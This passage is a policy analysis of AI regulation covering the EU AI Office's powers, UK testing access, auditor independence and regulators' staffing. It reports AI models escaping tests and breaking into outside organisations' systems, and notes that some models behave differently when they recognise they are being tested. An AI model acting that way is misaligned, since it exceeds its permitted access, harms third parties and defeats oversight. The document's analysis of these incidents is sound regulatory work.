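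A provider can use the code to show that it meets these duties, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity. The Act attaches that presumption to harmonised standards and common specifications, which the Commission cites or adopts through a formal procedure. Experts wrote the code in consultation with companies, academics and civil society, but no national standards organisations voted on it and the Commission did not cite it as a standard. In the Digital Omnibus, legislators described the codes as having "limited legal effect" and for that reason removed the Commission's power to approve them through an implementing act.

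Suppose a developer signs the code, follows its procedure for assessing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and releases the model. If the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, doubts the assessment, the developer can cite the code as evidence that its method was sound. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard instead, the AI Office would have to presume that it had complied unless the Office could show otherwise. A developer that rejects the code can comply in another way but must show that its alternative is adequate.

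The code was quicker to produce than the standards. The experts began in autumn 2024 and finished in about ten months, without needing national organisations to agree. They left companies to set the hardest number, the acceptable level of risk. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer must define its own risk tiers, explain which level it considers acceptable, and stop or change course if a model exceeds it. The AI Office can question that choice, but the code sets no common limit for it to apply to every developer.

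## How regulators get evidence about AI systems

To dispute a developer's claim that a model's risk is acceptable, the AI Office needs to know what the developer found in its tests and whether those tests were sound. The developer holds most of that information, and regulators differ widely in how much of it they can demand.

### From a company's summary to a visit on site

The table ranks the kinds of evidence a regulator might hold, starting with the one that depends most on the company's word.

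| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own summary | What the company will claim in public | Whether the claim is true, or which results the company left out |
| Internal documents, such as test plans and risk assessments | Which dangers the company considered, how it planned to test for them and who approved the release | Whether staff did what the documents describe |
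| Test logs | Each question, each answer, the version under test and any failed runs | Dangers for which the company never tested |
| Direct testing of the model | How the model responds to questions its developer has not seen | How the developer trained it, or how it behaves in everyday use |
| Inspection on site | Which versions are running, who can reach them and how staff work | What happens on other days, or faults the inspector cannot recognise |

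Suppose a developer states in a summary that its chatbot declined 98 per cent of dangerous requests (the figures are invented). The test plan lists 500 requests, all in English. An official learns from the logs that seven of the ten failures concerned self-harm, and that the company ran the test four times and published the best result. The regulator then sends the chatbot 500 new requests in Polish, and it declines only 80 per cent of them. An inspector visits the company and finds that employees use a more capable version that nobody outside the company has tested.

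The summary remained accurate, but each new kind of evidence changed what an official could conclude from it. Similarly, researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen's cheating in 2014 by measuring exhaust on the road.

Evidence lower in the table doesn't replace the evidence above it. An official who questions a chatbot for a week will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, while the developer's logs of real use may contain hundreds of examples. Some models also recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. Results also depend on how much access the testers have. In Anthropic's exercise, where teams looked for a model's hidden objective, the one team that failed could only talk to the model.

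Incident reports and whistleblowers can alert a regulator to problems it didn't know to ask about. But a company writes its own incident reports and may not send them. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report required by the AI Act after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

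### Britain relies on agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models directly, often before their release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. But the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and only new legislation could give it that power.

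On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

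The Trump administration then reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited a Telegraph report of 11 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two press reports. That is short, but tests before release often have to fit into a few weeks. If a company had launched a model during the gap, the institute could have examined it only after its release.

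Voluntary access let the institute start work in 2023 without waiting for Parliament, and a company may speak more openly to testers who cannot fine it. But the company can end the arrangement without giving a reason, and the institute has nowhere to appeal. The institute is most likely to lose access when the company and the government disagree, which is when the evidence matters most.

A British law would only partly solve this problem. Parliament could ban a company from selling a model in Britain until the institute had tested it, but it could not make an American company ignore a request from the US government. The company might then release the model late in Britain or not at all. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes an American review scheme that is also voluntary and gives the government no authority to block a launch.

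### The EU can demand access

The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that from that date information requests and, "where necessary, access to models will become mandatory" (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

Article 92 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The article does not provide for visits to a company's premises. A further regulation covers how providers must open their models to evaluators, how the Commission selects experts and how it protects confidential information. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future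 of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The AI Office first used its power to request information on 24 August, when it sent formal requests under the heading "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to describe how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports.

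By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Britain's institute, by contrast, could only have accepted the first set of documents or asked the companies to volunteer more.

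By early December, the office does not appear to have used its stronger powers, which include forced model evaluations, recalls and fines. The only enforcement made public consists of information requests. Part of the reason may be that the office can evaluate a model to check a company's compliance only after finding that the information it requested is insufficient. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and after that it can impose a fine. The office may also lack capacity. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, the commissioner said that the EU aimed to have additional evaluation capacity operating by 2027.

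Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, said that information requests are a necessary first step but cannot enforce the Act on their own, Soares reports. Of the kinds of evidence in the table, a request can bring the office documents and perhaps logs. Unless the office also queries the model itself, it will learn only about dangers that the developer chose to test for.

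### Whether the AI Act reaches a test that escapes

The investigation also raised a question about the law's scope, because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were being tested at the time. Anthropic and Google have since disclosed that their models also entered the systems of real organisations during testing, with three organisations affected in each case.

Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that this exemption puts such tests out of the AI Office's reach. The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce serious risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run.

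The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. A developer whose model breaks into a real company during a test can therefore argue that it planned a laboratory test and did not intend the model to leave the laboratory. The legislators apparently did not foresee that a laboratory test could become a real-world event by accident.

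Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, centred on when a company places something on the market. The Commission's reading is strongest for a model that the developer later releases, because the developer must have assessed that model's risks and the office can hardly check the assessment without asking what happened in the tests. The reading is weakest for a model that the developer never releases, even though such a model could still damage other people's computers.

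Even if the Commission is right about the scope, its strongest remedies are poorly suited to these cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". All three measures remove a model from the European market, but a model still in a Californian laboratory has never been on that market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can also say that it has shut the model down and now uses another.

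Pandit suggests holding OpenAI and Anthropic to the Code of Practice, which both signed and which commits them to reassess risks after a serious incident and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Regulators could also specify measures in advance, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the fault. These ideas would work sooner than a new law. For a lasting solution, legislators could state that the exemption ends once a model under test reaches a system its developer does not control. The European Commission has at least sought advice by convening its panel of independent scientists on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

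### What the FDA receives and what the public sees

A regulator may hold good evidence that nobody else can check. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software that uses AI to read scans, before manufacturers may sell them. The manufacturer sends the FDA a detailed, confidential submission, and the public gets a summary.

In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) examined these summaries for AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2021 and 2025. They downloaded 1,105 and searched them for words such as "fairness", "bias" and "explainability". After a manual check, they excluded 586 that contained no relevant evidence. Seven researchers reviewed the remaining 519 against six principles from an international guideline for medical AI, and recorded whether each summary contained evidence for each principle.

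All the reported percentages are shares of the 519. The last column of the table recalculates them as shares of all 1,105 summaries, assuming the excluded ones really contained no evidence.

| Principle | Evidence that counted, for example | Share of the 519 | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Stress tests, or results on noisy or missing data | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Universality | Validation at several hospitals or on outside data | 33.5% | 15.7% |
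| Usability | Tests with users, or feedback from clinicians | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness | Results for separate groups of patients | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Traceability | Records of data and model versions, logs, continuing checks | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability | Heat maps, or the features behind a result | 3.5% | 1.6% |

None of the 519 summaries had evidence for all six principles, and 128 had no evidence for any, which is the 24.7 per cent reported in the paper's abstract. Including the 586 summaries that the researchers excluded, 714 had no evidence, or 65 per cent of the total.

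The true figures may be somewhat better. The search words did not include "subgroup" or "heat map", so the search could have missed manufacturers that reported such evidence in plain terms. To guard against this, the researchers also read summaries in which the search had found nothing. But their standard was generous, since a single heat map counted as evidence of explainability even if nobody had checked its accuracy.

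The share of summaries that contained evidence on fairness rose from 12.8 per cent in 2021 to 33.5 per cent in 2025, while the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2 to 16.2 per cent. The chance that a summary covered at least three principles did not change significantly.

Salih and colleagues did not see the confidential submissions, so their audit cannot show that the FDA cleared devices without this evidence. A manufacturer may have sent the FDA separate results for men and women and left them out of the summary, or it may never have produced them. A hospital deciding whether to buy the device cannot tell which. The researchers recommend a standard section on trustworthiness in every summary. The FDA could partly meet this recommendation without revealing trade secrets by publishing, for each device, a list of the kinds of evidence it received and the number of patients behind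 each.

### Who pays the auditor, and who checks it

Hospitals, lenders and regulators that cannot examine a system themselves could rely on an independent auditor. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that buyers cannot distinguish careful developers from those that merely use the same language, and so give neither much credit. Openness can be a disadvantage, because a company that publishes its system's weaknesses gives rivals and litigants a list of them. According to the paper, independent certification would let careful developers prove that they are careful. The Digital Trust Council, which published the paper, advocates such certification, but the problem is real. In a survey of 56 venture capital investors cited in the paper, 73 per cent expected companies with stronger responsible AI practices to do better financially, but only 14 per cent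 rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

An audit may deserve no more trust than the company's own summary if the company pays for it. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so a strict auditor risks losing the client. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues measured the effect on factory audits in Gujarat, India. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the true figure was 59 per cent. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

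AI regulators could copy all three changes, but the third would be harder. A second inspector can check the first one's readings by putting a probe in the same chimney, whereas a second AI auditor may choose different questions and reach a different result even if neither auditor cheated.

Auditors also need accreditation, which is a check that they are competent. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredits laboratories and certification bodies in many industries. It needs standards to judge them against, and few exist for AI. Certifiers can already audit a company against the ISO/IEC 42001 management standard, but the certificate covers the company's procedures, not any model's error rate. The European standards on accuracy and robustness are unfinished, so an auditor of a frontier developer may have little to apply except the developer's own safety framework, even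 if it is vague.

The British government took up these problems in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025. Assurance is its term for independent checks such as audits and certification. The government planned to bring together specialist bodies to draft a voluntary code of ethics for auditors, describe the skills they need and work out what information companies should give them. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. These are sensible first steps for a young profession, but they leave a company free to refuse an audit, choose its auditor and withhold its logs.

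Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the AI Security Institute to help set the requirements for auditing firms, which UKAS could then certify. The institute's staff know more about testing frontier models than most private auditors do, but ministers would have to widen its remit beyond security research. Several other national institutes already use its free testing software, Inspect, which could become the common tool. Shared software would make results easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide which results count as a pass.

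### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a US law that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The law would also let the government block risky training.

Evaluators inside a laboratory could see logs, talk to engineers and examine models used only internally. They could gather evidence on tests like the one that escaped in July before the company decides what to report. A legal duty would also remove the disadvantage that Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe, since every large developer would have to reveal its weaknesses to the same evaluators.

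David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge has some merit, because a rule that Anthropic helped to design could protect it from competition. Anthropic can afford a team to host evaluators, while a smaller rival may struggle to. Most of the few people who can write the tests also work for the leading developers or used to.

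Banking shows that closeness between regulators and companies is a risk even without such a motive. American supervisors have long stationed examiners at the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review from David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University. He found that the New York Fed's examiners had been too deferential to the banks they supervised.

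The risk of capture is a reason to design the scheme carefully, but leaving companies in control of the evidence would suit them even better. A public body could appoint the evaluators, move them between developers every year or two and pay them from a levy on the whole industry, much as the Gujarat experiment did with its auditors. A revenue threshold like the $500 million in Illinois's law would spare small companies. Academics and smaller developers should be able to criticise the test methods, even if the questions stay secret.

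## What staff, money and skills regulators need

Stationing evaluators in every leading laboratory and rotating them every year or two would take more specialists than most governments employ. Regulators also have too few staff for simpler work, such as reading the documents they can already demand.

### The jobs in applying a test

Suppose a regulator has to enforce a law that gives people the right to a meaningful explanation when they are refused a loan. This involves at least six tasks.

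| Job | What it involves here | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the goal | Deciding what makes an explanation "meaningful" | Law, knowledge of lending |
| Setting the threshold | Proposing how many applicants must understand it, and defending the number in public | Statistics, economics, consultation |
| Testing | Running altered applications through the bank's model | Machine learning, software engineering, design of experiments |
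| Inspecting | Checking which version of the model the bank runs and how staff use it | Computer security, interviewing |
| Investigating | Finding out, after complaints, why the model refused a particular group | Data analysis, preserving evidence |
| Litigating | Proving the breach in court | Advocacy, expert witnesses who can explain a model to a judge |

Few people can do more than two or three of these jobs. An engineer may show that a refusal letter gives the wrong reason, but the case can still fail if nobody recorded which version of the model the engineer tested.

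The staff a regulator needs depends on who audits the companies. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), which compared auditing in nine high-risk industries, found that monitoring staff make up a high share of the workforce when regulators do their own audits. A regulator that leaves audits to private firms needs fewer testers, but it still needs people who can recognise a bad audit.

Article 70(3) of the EU AI Act requires national authorities to have "a sufficient number of personnel permanently available" with an in-depth understanding of AI, data and other subjects. *Creating Cybersecurity Regulatory Mechanisms, as Seen Through EU and US Law* (2025) presents the article as a model for cybersecurity regulators. It is an advance, because most laws don't specify what skills regulators need. But it sets no minimum number of staff, so a government that appointed three officials could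 claim to have met the requirement.

### The EU's staff

Stan reported that the AI Office unit responsible for the most capable models had 36 people in July 2026, days before the office's new powers took effect. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 of the office's more than 140 staff. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times count of about 40 in late September. The counts may differ because some include people on temporary contracts or in neighbouring teams.

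Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission in an open letter to raise the number of staff from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' Czech report *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). A study by the policy group Pour Demain gives the same target. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes it as at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models. Staff outside the safety unit may also do this work, so the gap between 36 and 160 could be smaller than it looks.

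In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted more staff than the target, with over 200 people working on the AI rules. The office then had about 85 staff, of whom around 30 worked on implementing the Act. Its staff has since grown by more than half, but its duties have grown too. The Digital Omnibus, as the Commission proposed it in November 2025, would also make the office supervise AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, and AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Commission planned to hire 53 more people for this centralised work and for a scheme in which companies try out systems under supervision, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*.

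National authorities are responsible for most other high-risk systems, including credit scoring and recruitment software. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported in March that most EU countries had missed the August 2025 deadline for setting up these authorities. When the Act's transparency rules took effect in August 2026, the Danish government had still not settled who would supervise them. Its bill had lapsed at the March election. The chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council said that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

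*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that Germany's draft law proposed 100 full-time posts for its national body. The same staff would also have to run a supervised testing scheme and a help desk for companies. Suppose half of them carry out inspections for 44 weeks a year, and each inspection takes four person-weeks (the split and the times are invented). They could complete 550 inspections a year. If Germany had 10,000 high-risk systems in use, they could inspect each one about once every 18 years.

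### Britain's institute and its regulators

Britain has spent far more on testing frontier models than on helping its existing regulators with AI. In 2024 the UK government announced £10 million to "jumpstart" those regulators' AI capabilities. If the thirteen regulators that published AI plans that spring had shared the money equally, each would have received about £770,000. That would pay for fewer than eight specialists for one year, assuming each costs £100,000 including overheads. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee judged the sum clearly insufficient, especially compared with the leading developers' revenues.

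The AI Security Institute began with £100 million in 2023. By August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The article puts the AI Office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half the institute's.

None of the institute's staff can fine a developer, so counting them as enforcement staff would overstate Britain's ability to enforce rules. A sector regulator that wanted to prosecute a lender over an AI system would have to find its own investigators and lawyers.

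### How many models can 36 people review?

A rough calculation shows how quickly a small unit runs out of time. Apart from the total of 36 staff, the figures are invented. Suppose 18 of the 36 review models, while the others handle legal work, policy and management. If each reviewer works 44 weeks a year, the unit has

18 × 44 = 792 person-weeks

If a full review takes 40 person-weeks, it can complete 792 ÷ 40 = 19.8, or 19 full reviews and most of another.

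That might be enough if each developer released one model a year and never updated it. If developers update their models every month, whether it is enough depends on how closely the unit checks each update. The table is based on one full review and eleven updates a year. The last column repeats the calculation for a unit of 160 staff, again with half of them reviewing.

| Work on each update | Person-weeks per model per year | Models covered with 36 staff | Models covered with 160 staff |
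|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 19 | 88 |
| 5 person-weeks | 95 | 8 | 37 |
| 10 person-weeks | 150 | 5 | 23 |
| A full review (40 person-weeks) | 480 | 1 | 7 |

Even a unit with 160 staff could fully review every monthly version of only seven models, so a rule on which updates need a new assessment can matter more than hiring. If officials could safely cut the work on each update from 10 person-weeks to 5, the present unit would cover eight models instead of five with no new staff.

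Annual totals also don't show whether enough reviewers are available at a given time. Eighteen reviewers can do 72 person-weeks of work in four weeks, but two full reviews need 80, so the unit could not finish both in time if two developers wanted to release models in the same month. An incident investigation that occupied six reviewers for 22 weeks would use 132 person-weeks and reduce the number of full reviews from 19 to 16.

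The 40-person-week estimate is the weakest part of the calculation. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* estimates that checking a model against standard benchmarks, including some for truthfulness and fairness, takes one to three person-weeks. Most of the 40 would go on slower tasks, such as trying to break the model's safeguards, examining the company's security and answering the company's objections. If a full review took only 20 person-weeks, the unit could do 39 a year.

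### What older regulators spend

Regulators of medicines, nuclear power and aircraft are much larger, partly because they have far more to supervise. The FDA's 2024 budget was $7.2 billion, including $4.6 billion for the safety of medical products, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI. The FDA's medical work covers about 30,000 products and 40,000 factories and development sites, so its medical budget comes to roughly $150,000 a year for each product. The proposal reasonably concludes that a regulator of frontier AI would need a much smaller budget than the FDA's, because it would oversee few developers.

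Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because it also involves a small number of complex installations that could cause a disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has about 2,800 staff and oversees 94 power reactors, along with fuel plants and other users of radioactive material. That is about 30 people per reactor, and at least two inspectors normally work full-time at each power station. If the AI Office's 36 people supervised ten models, there would be fewer than four people per model. Reactors also change much less from month to month than AI models do.

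*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* concludes that public bodies in large jurisdictions such as the EU or the US may need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. The target of 160 seems low by comparison. But none of these comparisons shows how many staff would be enough, because nobody knows how many more serious faults an additional reviewer would find.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows what can happen when a government decides not to pay for the staff a regulator needs. The FAA lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that it would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all such work itself. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed in the previous six months, killing 346 people. A House of Representatives committee later found that several Boeing employees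 acting for the FAA had failed to pass on important safety information.

An AI regulator that relied on a developer's own engineers to test its models would face a conflict of interest. It might have little choice at first, since those engineers know the models best. It can reduce the risk by choosing some tests itself and having its own staff repeat a sample of the developer's tests.

### Sharing experts between regulators

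Regulators could share training and expertise instead of each hiring a full team. In 2022 Mhairi Aitken, David Leslie and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a study of what the country's regulators needed. It found large differences in readiness. Some regulators already had data scientists, while smaller ones had trouble recruiting anyone with the right skills. Regulators also lacked ways to learn from each other. The study recommended a common hub, independent of the government, that would bring regulators together, train their staff and give them access to experts.

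The hub that ministers funded in 2024 was a pilot service, run through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, that advised companies developing AI. It could save a company from asking four regulators the same question, but it did not lend engineers to small regulators.

The EU has gone further towards a shared pool. In 2026 the Commission appointed 60 independent experts to two-year terms on a Scientific Panel that advises the AI Office and national authorities, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). Their subjects include evaluating and classifying models. A panel member can tell officials in a small country whether a company's test makes sense, which may save them weeks of work. But if each member worked two weeks a year, the panel would supply 120 person-weeks, enough for three full reviews in the invented example.

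A shared pool of experts works best for questions that several regulators have in common, such as how to measure a model's error rate, and less well for questions about one sector. An expert on language models may not know which mistakes a nurse would catch, so the health regulator still needs someone who does. Regulators may also all want the same experts after a major incident.

### A new agency and what it would have to pay

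A new agency can concentrate scarce staff in one place, but most EU countries have spread enforcement across existing regulators, such as data protection and financial authorities. ADAPT Centre's *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* found this arrangement in 67 per cent of the jurisdictions it mapped, while 26.7 per cent gave the main role to a single body. Existing regulators have legal powers and know their sectors, but each has to compete for the same few engineers.

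The example of Britain's AI Security Institute suggests that a new body can recruit quickly if the government relaxes its usual rules. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that it works like "great startups within government". The institute can pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles.

The AI Office, by contrast, can hire only EU citizens and faces pressure to balance the nationalities among its staff. Recruitment takes months, and some applicants accept other jobs in the meantime. In autumn 2025 it was advertising lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn over a million. It had not yet hired a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. At least two of its employees moved to the British institute that year.

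Higher pay would help, but no government can match what AI companies pay. A regulator can compete better by offering access to several developers' models and the chance to work in the public interest. Relaxing nationality rules and speeding up hiring would cost less than raising salaries, although both would be harder politically.

Regulators can fill gaps sooner through secondments, in which an employer lends staff for a limited time. An American scheme lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and non-profit organisations, but not from commercial companies. This avoids the clearest conflict of interest but excludes many of the people who have trained a frontier model.

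In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want the US Congress to create an expert agency for AI and the markets around it, including data and cloud computing. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had proposed a narrower, industry-run body that summer, modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body could hire quickly and pay industry salaries. But Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees its work. An AI version would have no such laws or oversight unless Congress acted first. They also cite Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, which doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with SEC oversight.

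### Charging the companies

Fees on industry give a regulator an income that grows with its workload. The FDA gets nearly half its budget this way. Congress introduced fees for new drugs in 1992, after years of complaints about slow reviews, and the FDA used the money to hire reviewers. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001, according to the US General Accounting Office.

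In return for the fees, the FDA accepted deadlines for its decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to need a serious new warning. FDA officials disputed the analysis. If Carpenter's team is right, the deadlines were more of a problem than the fees themselves. *Certified Safe* recommends similar fees for frontier AI but warns that they could lead to regulatory capture. A legislature could limit that risk by setting the fee in law and not tying it to how fast the regulator approves models.

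The European Commission already charges the largest online platforms for supervising them under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. The fee is capped at 0.05 per cent of a company's worldwide annual net income. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets no such fee for developers of general-purpose models. Many of these developers make losses, so a fee on net income would raise little from them, but a fee on revenue could work. If five developers had combined revenue of €100 billion, a levy of 0.05 per cent would raise €50 million, slightly more than the AI Office's €46.5 million.

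In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the first fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act to set the calculation method. The court gave the Commission up to a year to correct the mistake.

### Sandboxes and AI tools

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a new system under a regulator's supervision, so officials can learn about the technology before it is in wide use. But regulators already need staff and expertise to run one. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that earlier sandboxes for financial technology took a great deal of staff time, because officials had to supervise each company closely. An AI sandbox also needs specialists in safety, ethics and fundamental rights. The host must coordinate with the regulators of data protection, equality, consumer rights and competition, who keep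 their own powers over the companies taking part.

The best-known results on sandboxes concern the companies that take part. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found in 2020 that firms entering the British financial regulator's sandbox raised about 15 per cent more capital afterwards. This suggests that investors valued the regulator's attention, but it does not show what officials learned or whether customers were safer. A national authority with five AI specialists might learn more by sending them to inspect systems already in use than by having them run a sandbox.

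AI tools could help a small staff decide what to inspect. Matthew Johnson, David Levine and Michael Toffel studied an American workplace safety programme that had picked some of its inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years. The researchers estimated that the programme could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose which workplaces to visit. They had detailed injury records, which most AI regulators lack.

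AI models can also read test logs and write new questions. If they cut the hypothetical review from 40 person-weeks to 30, the unit of 36 could do 26 full reviews a year instead of 19. But the models make mistakes, so staff would have to check a sample of their work. Most of the strongest models belong to the companies under review, so a regulator could use one developer's model to examine another's records, or run an open model on its own computers, where no developer can see its questions.

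### Staff who leave, and systems nobody checks

Specialists who join a regulator may not stay. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced the careers of FDA staff who reviewed cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for the drug industry. A reviewer who hopes for such a job might be lenient with a potential employer.

The evidence that regulators go easy on future employers is mixed. Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 SEC lawyers and found that, overall, those who later joined private law firms had pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skills. They also found some signs of leniency among lawyers who went to firms that defend clients against the SEC. A ban on working for any AI company after leaving could therefore do more harm than good, because it would put off the engineers a regulator most needs.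 A narrower rule, such as a year's wait before joining a developer whose model the person reviewed, would address the clearest conflict of interest and put off fewer of them.

Staff departures hurt small units more than large ones. If a team of 18 reviewers loses four in a year, and each replacement takes six months to hire and train, the team loses about 88 person-weeks, or more than two full reviews. It may also lose the only person who understood a particular company's systems.

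Frontier models attract most of the attention and much of the money, although people are more likely to encounter AI when they apply for a job or claim benefits. The systems used there are usually less capable and easier to test, but there are many more of them and their harms are less visible. Local enforcers can have even fewer resources. In New York City, for example, a consumer protection department enforces a law on hiring software. A government that spent its whole AI budget on frontier specialists would do little to help such departments.

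### Whether resources are the real limit

More staff cannot make up for missing powers. Britain's institute has several times as many people as the EU's safety unit, yet it could not compel access when American companies withheld models from it in autumn 2026. Staff also cannot apply a threshold that nobody has set. If no rule says how many loan applicants must understand a refusal letter, fifty new inspectors at a financial regulator would still have to guess.

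Political will can also matter more than headcount. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Anthropic had to cut off its latest models in June 2026 after the US Commerce Department invoked export controls. The department acted without a dedicated AI regulator, and lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman describe such action as less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary regulation. A determined government can stop a model quickly, but without specialists it will find it harder to tell whether the model is dangerous or when it is safe to release. In November 2026 the government's own AI safety centre had no leader, according to Euronews' *Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless* (2026).

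In the EU, a lack of resources is hard to separate from a lack of political will, because the Commission decides how many people to assign to the AI Office. A small staff can therefore be a sign of weak will. Uuk cites a New York Times finding that fears about competitiveness slowed the AI Act's implementation and that staffing and budget constraints hampered its enforcement. Voss has criticised the Commission's working methods as unsuited to such a fast-changing technology. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice doubted that the EU had the resources to enforce its rules.

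The AI Office's record so far fits either explanation. Information requests take few staff. Evaluations take many more, and the office has apparently not yet ordered any. Outside experts could carry them out, so the office's headcount does not rule them out, but the office would still need staff to direct the experts and defend the results.

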